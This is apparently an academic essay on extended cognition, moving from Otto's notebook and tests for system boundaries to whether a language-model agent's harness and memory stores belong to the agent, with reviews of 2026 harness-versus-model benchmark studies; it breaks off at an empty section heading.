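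They describe three levels of correction. In their example, Otto finds "11 East 53rd St." in his notebook, goes there and sees no museum. He telephones the museum, learns that the address is 11 West 53rd Street, and corrects the entry. At the second level, he notices that the notes he makes when drunk are unreliable, and changes how he takes notes. At the third, he develops a tremor that makes all his writing illegible, and gives up the notebook. Nat and the cord can't do anything like this, because the cord contains no representations to correct.

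One objection is that Otto makes all the corrections and the notebook makes none. Adams and Maher answer that Inga's memory doesn't correct itself either, but is still part of her mind. As with Clark's neuron, we shouldn't require each part to do what the whole does. This answers the objection that the notebook is too passive to be a part, but it doesn't show that the notebook belongs to the system that makes the corrections.

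The third level makes this problem clearer. If Otto gives up the notebook, whatever made that decision continues without the notebook, which suggests that Otto alone made it. Adams and Maher could reply that people sometimes stop relying on their own memory for names, which doesn't show that the memory was never part of them.

Adams and Maher have more difficulty with a librarian who corrects mistakes in a catalogue, improves the rules for making entries and eventually replaces the whole system. The librarian and the catalogue seem to meet the standard as well as Otto and his notebook do, but few people would call the catalogue part of the librarian's mind. Adams and Maher could accept that it is, or they could exclude it by adding conditions on how closely the librarian depends on it. Self-correction may then help to distinguish systems that think from those that do not, but the added conditions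 would decide whether the catalogue is part of the librarian's mind or a tool.

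## Tests for where a system ends

Philosophers have proposed several tests meant to identify the parts of a system without first agreeing on a mark of the cognitive. A successful test would make it easier to say whether the catalogue is part of the librarian's mind. A person multiplying 47 by 86 on paper is a good case for comparing the tests, because everyone agrees that the brain, the hand, the pencil and the written figures all contribute to the answer.

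When biologists study a mechanism, they have to separate its parts from its other causes. In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, Kaplan (2012) suggests using their method to study thinking too.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver described a test he called mutual manipulability. By this test, something is a component of an activity if altering it alters the activity as a whole, and altering the activity also alters it. The test combines two kinds of experiment. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues altered what monkeys were doing by vibrating their skin, and found brain cells that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues altered the cells directly, stimulating them electrically instead of vibrating the skin, and the monkeys could still compare the frequencies just as well.

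Suppose a person multiplying 47 by 86 on paper writes down 282 (47 times 6) and 3,760 (47 times 80) before adding them. If someone secretly changes 282 to 292, the answer will be 4,052 instead of 4,042. If we change the problem to 47 times 87, the first line will be 329. The written figures therefore pass the test in both directions, because they affect the calculation and are affected by it. The desk lamp fails because multiplying does nothing to it, even though switching it off stops the work. Kaplan likewise treats gravity as a background condition of reaching for things, since reaching does not change gravity.

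Oddly, the test excludes a multiplication table printed on the wall. A misprint in the table could change the answer, just as a change to the written figures could, but the table stays the same whatever the person multiplies. Kaplan accepts a similar result for geckos. Some surfaces give a gecko a better grip than others, but gripping does not change the surface, so the surface is not part of the gripping mechanism. A tuna, by contrast, makes eddies with its tail and uses them to swim faster, so the eddies are part of its swimming mechanism. Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook probably passes too, because Otto would rewrite entries while doing tasks that need memory. But when Otto looks up the museum's address, he reads the notebook without changing it, so it is more like the table on the wall.

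Kaplan says that passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, so the table and the notebook could fail it and still be components. If so, the test could support extended cognition but never count against it. Kaplan's claim is also hard to reconcile with using failure to exclude gravity and the gecko's surface. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, find the same inconsistency in Craver's book.

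### Whether anyone can change a whole

In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a more basic objection. To find out whether one thing changes another, an experimenter has to change the first without affecting the second by some other route. Nobody can do this if writing the figures is part of multiplying. Anything that starts the multiplying also starts the writing, and it does so by a separate route, because a part is not an effect of the whole. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed.

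The same is true of the person's brain cells. If we take Craver's requirements literally, nothing inside or outside the head is a component of any cognitive process, which nobody in this debate believes.

We could relax the requirements and let an intervention change a whole and its parts together. But then we would need to know whether the figures were parts before we could tell which interventions to allow. Someone who thinks that multiplying happens in the brain will say that changing 282 to 292 gave the brain a misleading input, which is ordinary causation, while someone who thinks that the page is part of the process will say that we changed the process itself. Both expect the answer 4,052. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can show that something is not part of a cognitive process but never that it is. To go further, we have to compare the merits of rival models. Counting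 the figures as parts would explain why we can't change the written calculation without changing them, but counting them as causes is simpler.

Defenders of the test reply that nobody needs to intervene on a whole. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, divides the activity into stages. Working out 47 times 6 causes the person to write 282 on the page, and the written figure then causes the person to arrive at 4,042. Each step is ordinary causation, so we can test it in the ordinary way. The figures must also lie within the place and time of the activity, a condition that Craver set and Kaplan left out. Krickel uses sleep to show why this condition matters. Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other.

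Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, make a similar repair. On their account, a component is something that is causally between an activity's input and its output. If the input is the problem and the output is the spoken answer, we can run three experiments. We can set the problem and cover up the figures as the person writes them, to see whether the person does worse. We can write 282 and 3,760 on the page ourselves and see whether the person says 4,042. And we can set the problem and check that the person wrote the figures before answering.

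*Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) applies the repaired test to a real experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They could have memorised each block's colour and position in one look, but they usually looked at the pattern once before picking up a block and again before putting it down. When they had to keep their eyes still, they took about three times as long. Gillett and colleagues conclude that eye movements can perform some of the functions that psychologists usually attribute to memory in the brain.

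These repairs deal with the problem of intervening on a whole, but Baumgartner and Casini object that the repairs turn being a part into a kind of causing, when the test was supposed to distinguish the two. The result also depends on where we put the input and the output. The page lies between the spoken problem and the spoken answer, but if each step of the thinking starts at the eyes and ends at the hand, the page lies between steps and so outside all of them. A defender of embedded cognition will prefer this second description, and the three experiments give no reason to reject it.

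### Pencils, hands and hearts

Too many things also pass the test. The pencil passes because snapping its point interrupts the multiplying, and multiplying moves the pencil and wears it down. The hand passes too, since people need their bodies to do almost anything an experimenter can observe. Krickel notes that arm movements would also be components of the block-copying task, although nobody thinks this supports extended cognition.

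The heart may even pass, because a stressful problem could make it beat faster, and stopping it would stop the multiplying. We can exclude the heart by requiring causal specificity, because no change to someone's heartbeat would change their answer from 4,042 to 4,052. But that requirement doesn't exclude the hand, which has fine-grained influence over what appears on the page.

Krickel's solution is to look at the general ability that a task is supposed to reveal. A component of the task is cognitive only if it is also a component in every other way of testing that ability in the same kind of subject. People could type the figures or dictate them to someone else, so neither the pencil nor the hand is a cognitive component of multiplication. If some people of the kind being studied can do the calculation in their heads, the written figures are not cognitive components of multiplying either,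 but they may still be cognitive components of multiplying by the written method.

Krickel's best candidate for a cognitive component outside the brain is gesture. People gesture while solving many kinds of spatial problem, and do worse when they are not allowed to. Eye movements are a less certain candidate, because nobody seems to have checked whether blindfolded people could copy a pattern of blocks by touch. Showing that something contributes in every version of a task would take many experiments, for brain areas as much as for gestures.

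### Contributing together across many tasks

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, starts from the flexibility of human behaviour. People can talk, cook and prove theorems, and can switch between these when they need to. Rupert thinks they can do this because they have a lasting set of mechanisms that work together in many combinations. His test, the conditional probability of co-contribution, identifies the members of this set by how reliably they contribute to the same behaviour.

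Suppose we observe someone on 100 occasions of each of four kinds of behaviour and count how often each of three things contributes. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of behaviour | Attention mechanism | Short-term memory mechanism | Pencil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Talking | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Finding the way | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Playing cards | 100 | 90 | 0 |

For each kind of behaviour, we take every pair of causes and calculate the probability that each contributes, given that the other does. In multiplying, the probability that the pencil contributes given that attention does is 80/100, or 0.8, and the probability that attention contributes given that the pencil does is 80/80, or 1. If memory and the pencil contribute together on 72 occasions, the probability of memory given the pencil is 0.9, and that of the pencil given memory is 0.8. The probability of attention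 given memory is 1, and that of memory given attention is 0.9. All six probabilities for multiplying are therefore high.

In the other three kinds of behaviour, attention and memory still give two high probabilities each time, but the probability of the pencil given either of them is 0. The high probabilities are all at least 0.8, with a clear gap between them and the rest. We count how many of the high probabilities each thing is involved in. Attention and memory are each involved in 10, and the pencil in 4. If we added 16 more kinds of behaviour in which the person never used a pencil, attention and memory would each reach 42 and the pencil would stay at 4. In his full procedure, Rupert also includes groups of three or more, and draws the boundary of the system at a second gap, between the things with high counts and those with low ones.

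The pencil therefore falls outside the system, but not because it is outside the head. It could score as high as attention and memory if the person used the same pencil just as often in the other three activities, to take notes, sketch maps and keep score. Rupert accepts that a phone might qualify in this way. A pair of glasses worn all day would seem to qualify too, which is harder to accept.

Clark objected that the brain may consist largely of modules, which work in isolation from one another. If the test measures how much things interact, it could divide such a brain into many separate systems. Rupert answers that the test doesn't measure interaction. Attention and memory would each score 10 in our example even if no signal passed between them. This answers Clark well but weakens the connection with flexibility, because things can reliably contribute on the same occasions without being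 able to work together.

Colin Klein raised two other problems. One is that a mechanism for self-control may contribute to many tasks without often being active alongside any particular mechanism. Rupert replies that the relevant probability is that of self-control given each of the other mechanisms. This can be high for many of them, since hardly anyone can write or calculate without staying on task, even if few of them are highly probable given self-control.

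Klein's other objection concerns light, which contributes to everything people do by sight. Rupert excludes oxygen because it supports every process in the body and does nothing distinctive for thinking, but light does something distinctive for vision. Rupert replies that the system consists of lasting things that contribute repeatedly, whereas any particular bit of light contributes once and is gone. This requirement excludes light, but it doesn't clearly exclude a lamp that someone works by every evening. It also excludes the figures on the page, at least if the person throws the page away afterwards.

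The test also depends on how we count kinds of behaviour. If we counted long division, bookkeeping and sketching separately, the pencil would score higher. Rupert starts with everyday categories and expects cognitive science to improve on them. That is reasonable, but it means a decision about how to classify tasks could change the pencil's status.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the variables inside it from those outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. In symbols:

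P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s. In a causal network without loops, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects.

Suppose the person is copying one digit from the page while multiplying. There are four variables: the digit on the page, the digit the eyes pick up, the digit the brain settles on and the digit the hand writes. Each causes the next. The digit on the page is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and each step preserves the digit nine times out of ten.

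If we know only that the page shows a 4, the probability that the brain settles on 4 is 0.82. This is the chance that both steps go right (0.81) plus the chance that two mistakes cancel out (0.01). If we know that the eyes picked up a 4, the probability is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 even if we learn that the page shows a 9. If we also know that the hand wrote a 4, the probability rises to about 0.99, and again the page makes no difference. The eyes and the hand therefore form a blanket around the brain, with the page outside.

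This fits the common idea that the mind lies between perception and action, which Chalmers thought was behind the strongest objection to the extended mind. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to make that idea precise, but concludes that the mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment. The multiplication example shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher chooses a problem and reads it out, and the person works it out on paper and says the answer. The four variables are now the teacher's choice, the words the person hears, the combined state of the brain and page, and the spoken answer. The words and the answer form a Markov blanket around the brain and page.

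But blankets are easy to find. In the first example, the page also has one, because the eyes separate it from the brain and the hand. Nobody would conclude that the page has a mind, so a theory of where minds end needs another way to choose among blankets.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more general objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Pearl treated a blanket as a feature of a model that helps us work out which variables we can ignore. Researchers influenced by the neuroscientist Karl Friston have also treated blankets as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics does not justify this step without further assumptions about how the model relates to the world. In the example of the copied digit, if we leave the eyes out of the model, the page becomes the direct cause of the brain's state and so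 part of its blanket, although nothing on the desk has changed.

Memory can also stop the eyes and hand from separating the brain from the page. A minute after writing 282, the person may look out of the window and still remember the number. The brain and the page remain correlated, but the present state of the eyes and hand contains no information about the number. The blanket separates the brain from the page only if it also includes the past states of the eyes and hand.

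### One calculation and several boundaries

The tests differ most clearly over the figures on the page. The figures pass the mutual manipulability test because they carry intermediate results from one stage of the calculation to the next. Rupert's test excludes them from the system because they contribute to only one calculation. Under the Markov blanket test, they can be inside, outside or on the boundary, depending on which variables we choose.

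Some of this disagreement arises because the tests are used to explain different things. Craver and colleagues define a mechanism by what it does. A worm has a mechanism for backing away from a touch on the head, for example, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. If we ask how this person got from the problem to 4,042, it is natural to include the page in the mechanism. Rupert wants to explain why psychologists get consistent results from the same people even when they change the materials. A lasting system inside the person explains this well, and a system that gained and lost a sheet of paper every few minutes would not. So the page could be part of the mechanism for this calculation without being part of the lasting system that will do the next one.

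The boundary depends on the question, but it is not arbitrary. Once we have asked how the person got to 4,042, it is a matter of fact that changing 282 changes the answer and that multiplying does not change the lamp. Defenders of extended cognition need the boundary to include the page, but they also need the process inside it to be thinking. Mutual manipulability can't establish that the process is thinking, because the tuna and its eddies also pass the test.

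## What lies outside the model in a language-model agent

A person who multiplies on paper can still do small sums without it, but a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can only produce more text until other software connects it to something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that controls how it runs. The harness writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, runs tools and keeps track of the task, in a loop that runs without a person guiding each step.

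### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that prints dates wrongly. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, the request, a list of tools, and a note from last week saying that this project writes dates with the day first. The model produces text containing a command to run the project's tests. It can't run anything itself, so the harness extracts the command, runs the tests and adds a report of two failures to the prompt. The harness also saves a memory entry about the failed tests, then runs the model again. This time the model produces a corrected line of code, which the harness writes into the file. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

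The information that guides a language-model agent's behaviour is in three places: the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training has set; the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once; and external storage, which holds everything else.

| Place | What it holds in the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | general knowledge of programming and dates | further training |
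| Context window | the instructions, the request, the note, the test report | the harness, at every step |
| External storage | the saved note, the memory entry, the program's files | the harness and its tools |

Running a language model does not change its weights. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number, keep it secret and do sums with it. This is hard for a model on its own, because anything that carries over from one reply to the next is either in the text or has to be worked out again from it.

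### Crediting the model

Most people would say that the model fixed the dates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces this habit of crediting the model to the first years of modern language models. Developers then identified a system's abilities almost entirely with its weights, partly because models improved predictably as they grew. They later paid more attention to prompts, and then to harnesses, but people still often describe progress as a race for larger models. The model is therefore the central processor here, and "the model did it" is the explanation that causal spread would correct.

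The saved note is a clear case of non-trivial causal spread for anyone who had attributed the date format to the model alone. The model's general knowledge of dates doesn't include this project's convention, so the repaired program prints 5 March as 05/03 rather than 03/05 because of the note.

Zhou and colleagues group what developers have moved out of the model under three headings: memory, skills and protocols. They borrow Donald Norman's point that a shopping list replaces the task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Memory systems do the same for a model by letting it use a stored fact instead of regenerating it from its weights. Skills are written procedures that save the model from working out a long task afresh, and perhaps differently, each time. Protocols are fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents, so the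 model doesn't have to improvise the wording. The harness is the software in which all of these operate.

This is a good account of why harnesses help, but, like the argument from complementarity about notebooks, it leaves open whether the model does all the thinking and just has better tools. Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers for the practical point that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. They don't address whether the stores are parts of a mind.

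They also describe influences that run in both directions. Using a skill leaves records that become memories, and those memories affect which skills the agent uses later. The model and the harness take turns, and the weights stay the same, so a researcher can stop the loop, give the model the same prompt on its own and see what it tends to produce. The two-way influence therefore need not be the troublesome kind of continuous reciprocal causation. In this respect the agent is more like the steam engine and its governor than a pair of dancers.

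### Model, system or environment

Van Duijn and colleagues argue that before attributing a mental capacity to an agent, we should say whether we mean the model, the whole system or the system in its environment. A capacity that the bare model lacks may appear when the model has a harness or is placed among other agents. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players can give only limited hints, so a good player has to consider what a partner knows and why the partner gave a particular hint.

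Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) built these agents in *LLM-Coordination*. Their harness stored the rules and the previous moves, described the current state of the game to the model, and turned phrases such as "Reveal Bob's Red Color Cards" into legal moves. It also required the model to interpret what its partner was doing before choosing a move, then prompted it again to check that the move would not be a fatal mistake. The best agent, which used GPT-4-turbo, scored about half the maximum with these two steps but made fatal errors in every game without them. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the measured ability belongs partly to the framework.

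"Partly" seems right. The extra steps gave the model no new information about the cards, and the interpreting and checking used the same weights. Most of the other models barely scored, so the weights mattered a great deal. The harness led GPT-4-turbo to use an ability that it had but did not use unprompted. That ability was limited, since the best model chose the right joint move in fewer than 40% of the study's multiple-choice questions.

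*LLM-Coordination* tested models that are now old, but *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found a similar mixture of causes in 17 later models playing Hanabi. The same model's strategy could change markedly with the harness, and different models adopted different strategies when given identical context. The average score fell by 2.7 when the models had to track the game from their own earlier turns instead of receiving a program's deductions.

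Whether to study the model or the whole system depends on what we want to know. Someone looking for a good partner at Hanabi should test the whole system, but finding out whether a network represents what another player believes requires looking inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that almost all the evidence about such representations comes from models without a harness. They think the decisive experiment would be to alter one of these representations while an agent was playing, and they know of nobody who has done it.

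### Memory fast enough to count

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a test for when an external store becomes part of an agent's working memory, the information that it holds ready for use during a task. Reading and writing must be cheap relative to a reasoning step, and the loop must actually consult the store. They express the first requirement as the number of lookups that an agent can afford in each step:

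f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here r is the time a reasoning step takes, c is the time a lookup takes, and β is the largest share of the total time that memory may use. Suppose a reasoning step takes one second and memory may use 10% of the total. If the memory store is inside the agent's own program and its search software is on the same machine, a lookup takes about 0.00012 seconds, so the agent can make about 950 lookups per step. If the store and the search software are both across a network, a lookup takes about 0.31 seconds, and the agent can't make even one within the limit.

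Khan and Lipizzi tested whether speed affects what agents do by giving two models 24 security alerts over four turns. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates, and the models could see only the last four exchanges. Whenever a model decided to investigate an alert, the harness looked in the store and blocked the investigation if the agent had already done it. The harness could spend only 100 milliseconds per turn on these lookups, and once the time ran out, investigations went ahead unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi then slowed the lookups.

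| Delay added to each lookup | Lookups the agent could afford | Repeated investigations, GPT-5-nano | Repeated investigations, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five sets of alerts, with 12 possible repeats in each. The experiment isolates speed well, because the store would have given the same answers at every delay. But speed mattered only because of the 100-millisecond limit, and Khan and Lipizzi say that their claim depends on that limit. When they raised it to 500 milliseconds at the longest delay, GPT-5-nano's repeats fell from 7.2 to 1.6. With a simpler harness that copied the store into the prompt at the start of each turn, there were only 0.6 and 0.4 repeats, so a memory can be very useful without being available at every step.

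Their other experiment shows that speed isn't enough. A user planning a trip stated five requirements early in a conversation and asked for all of them later, when they were no longer in the context window. Without a store, four models recalled none. With tools for saving and recalling, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. The store still held all five, but the models had saved some requirements several times in different words, then searched only once with a tool that returned at most eight entries. When the harness silently blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. Models that had to restate every requirement in every reply recalled all five without a store, but over 25 turns this cost more than using one.

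Khan and Lipizzi compare these stores with Otto's notebook. They treat constant and easy access as a matter of speed, but whether the agent regularly consults the store and accepts what it finds depends on how the loop works. The trip store fails this standard because the models hardly ever read it. Khan and Lipizzi call only the store of past investigations working memory, and the harness consulted that store every time.

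However, the harness checked that store and acted on the result, and the model didn't have to read anything from it. If a companion kept Otto's notebook and stopped him at the door whenever he was about to repeat an errand, we wouldn't say that Otto remembered the errand, though we might say that the pair did. The store is the agent's memory only if the harness is already part of the agent, so this case can't show that the agent extends beyond the model.

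Because Khan and Lipizzi emphasize speed, they also accept the odd result that a slow store would be working memory for a slow enough thinker. If the same model ran ten times more slowly, it could make ten times as many lookups per step, and a distant database would count as its working memory even though the database had not changed. This is reasonable if "working" just describes how a memory fits the pace of a process. But they classify Otto's notebook, which is slower than a step of thought, as extended long-term memory. If a slow notebook can be part of Otto's mind, a slow database could be part of an agent's, and speed would only determine which kind of memory it was.

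They give a modest answer to Adams and Aizawa's objection that coupling doesn't make something part of a mind. They agree that no measurement of speed could show that something is part of a mind. But they claim that researchers already call the context window an agent's working memory, and that a store the agent reads within a single step does the same job. Someone could reply that the window is not memory either, only input. The stricter condition about non-derived content, which excluded Otto's notebook, would probably exclude the window too, because the window contains ordinary words. The comparison is therefore a reason to treat the window and the store alike, but not to count either as part of a mind.

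### Who would have the belief

The note about dates raises the question of who, if anyone, believes that this project writes the day first. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) hold in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that a sentence in a language agent's memory is a belief or a desire because of the role the architecture gives it. "I am eating" would be a belief if the harness used it as a record of what was happening, and a desire if the harness used it as a goal.

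On this view, the belief about dates would belong to the agent and not to the model. The agent would still put the day first if we replaced the model with another competent one and kept the note, but it might not if we kept the model and deleted the note. The same model could also run in another agent with a note to put the month first, and it would be strange to conclude that the model believed both. But an agent's beliefs need not all have the same basis. The belief that March has 31 days, if there is one, would depend on the weights and would turn up in every agent that used them.

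Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini extend this approach to consciousness. They start from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace that makes it available to many specialised processes. They take the theory to require four things of a conscious system:

- It has modules that work in parallel.
- Their outputs compete for entry to a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace influence which outputs get in.
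- The workspace maintains and processes what enters, partly to keep it coherent.
- The workspace sends the results back to enough of the modules.

They apply these conditions to the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character is a language agent that records its observations, beliefs and plans in one long file. To decide what to do, it retrieves the entries that rank highest for importance, recency and relevance. These agents do not fully meet the conditions, because they have no clearly separate modules and everything they observe enters the file without competition.

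Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then redesign the agents to have three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A selection function picks the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranking entries from the other two modules, and only these 50 entries can enter the workspace. The workspace uses them to plan and act, then returns the results to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans. All these changes are to the harness, so if the theory and this reading of it are correct, two agents with identical weights could differ in whether they were conscious. Asking whether a particular model is conscious would then be like asking whether a visual cortex is conscious without specifying the brain it belongs to.

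The conclusion depends on four conditions being enough for consciousness, which is doubtful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a network of about ten neurons might meet them. Researchers have also used the theory mainly to explain which information is conscious within a person, and it may not explain which systems are conscious at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sympathise with both objections. They reply that the most plausible extra requirements, such as the ability to represent things or to act, would exclude the tiny network but not the language agent.

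There may also be something like a workspace inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found a part of a language model's internal activity that holds only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes them available to many later computations. Disabling it impaired the model's flexible reasoning but not its ability to produce fluent text. The impairment was much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. Some of the workspace's functions can apparently be carried out either inside the network or in the text it writes, so global workspace theory doesn't automatically favour the larger system. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

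Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that there is an agent here, wherever the system's boundary is drawn. They hold that an agent must produce and maintain itself, have norms that arise from its own needs, and be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would die without food, and it does the swimming. A language model depends on people and machines to maintain it, gets its standards from training and does nothing until a prompt arrives. They call a chatbot a "library-that-talks" and find it hard even to say what the system would be, since the candidates include the text passing through, the operations that transform it and the hardware underneath.

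A harness helps with only one of these conditions. When the model's output becomes part of its next prompt, more of what happens originates with the system, but the system still doesn't maintain itself or have needs. On this account, drawing the system's boundary more widely isn't enough to make it a genuine agent.

This argument concerns agency, so it doesn't directly refute the argument about consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the science of consciousness gives no good reason to require such a demanding kind of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that if minds are a matter of processing information, it is difficult to deny that language models are agents. The two sides largely agree about how these systems work, but disagree about whether a mind needs a life of its own to maintain. Engineers could try to give an agent such a life, for example with a harness that made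 it earn the money for its own computing and shut it down when the money ran out. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably answer that the engineers had invented this need, unlike the bacterium's need for sugar.

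## What changes when the software around a model is replaced

An agent's success depends on both its model and its harness, so an improvement in one can look like an improvement in the other. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 325 experiments with coding agents, notes that some tests keep the harness fixed to compare models. Measuring the effect of a harness requires changing it while keeping the model and the tasks fixed. Several studies from 2026 did this, and their results differ on whether the model or the harness matters more.

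### One model with different harnesses

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one harness and 34% with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took this comparison from a public leaderboard. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change of harness, and o4-mini's score changed by nearly 48 percentage points.

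The leaderboard covers many models and several harnesses, but many combinations are untested. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed a copy of the leaderboard's data that, for these tasks, covered only 26 of the 48 possible combinations of 24 models and two harnesses. Hardly any of the models had run with both harnesses, so we don't know how large the gap would have been for the others.

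Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models on 100 SWE-bench tasks with each of three harnesses, and ran every combination twice. The minimal harness let the history grow without summarising it and did not retry failed tools. The improved harness added summaries of old steps and retries. The full harness also checked the model's work, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

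| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52 | 59 | 60.5 |

Replacing the minimal harness with the full one raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. With any one harness, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Chance does not explain the improvement, because the two runs of each combination of model and harness differed by at most one task in total.

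The rankings are less secure. The order of two models reversed between two harnesses in six of the nine possible comparisons, but three of these reversals depend on a half-point difference, equivalent to one task solved in one of the two runs.

The design also favoured finding a larger effect from the harness than from the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these models for their nearly equal scores on another leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and deliberately made the harnesses different. They acknowledge this by limiting their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and they don't expect the ratio of 7.8 to hold elsewhere.

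### Studies in which the model mattered more

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran with a shared harness, Terminus-2, and with its developer's own harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

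The models tested ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the small and cheap GPT-5-nano, so large differences were to be expected. No test paired Claude Code with a GPT model, or OpenAI's harness Codex with a Claude model, so the result also doesn't show what happens when a model has to work in a harness that a competitor built for its own models.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran every model with every harness in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 642 programming tasks and counted one attempt per task for each combination. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gave the model only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files, and had no such limit. These are the percentages of tasks solved.

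| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

In their analysis, the task accounts for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction of model and harness for 0.4%. None of these explains the remaining 65%.

The figure of 0.3% understates the harness's importance. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance in whether individual attempts succeeded, most of which comes from luck and differences in task difficulty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared average scores, in which differences between tasks largely cancel out. Of the variance between the nine combinations in the second table, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness for 9% and their interaction for 11%. For the first table, the shares are 3%, 88% and 9%. The two results still differ, but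 by less than comparing 0.3% with a ratio of 7.8 would suggest.

The harness had a larger effect on how many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a model used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million with each of the three harnesses, so the effect depended on the model too.

### When a harness suits one model better than another

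An agent's weakness can lie in its model, its harness or how the two work together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of agent design around this distinction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured all three. It ran each of five open-weight models with each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, making 8,025 runs in total. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and using hospital websites.

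Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. When the task was finding facts in patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% by itself and 40% with the interaction included.

Wang and colleagues also built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. One part let the model keep a plan and displayed it at every turn. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B's already low score on the website tasks fell almost to zero, and its runs typically ended after 63 turns instead of about 176. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the same on these tasks with or without a plan. A single figure for how much a planning tool helps would therefore be misleading.

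The best harness varied from model to model. On the clinical calculations, for example, one harness did best with three of the five models, but the other two models each did best with a different one. Most of these leads were small, and the best harness was clearly ahead of the second best in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task.

### Why the results disagree

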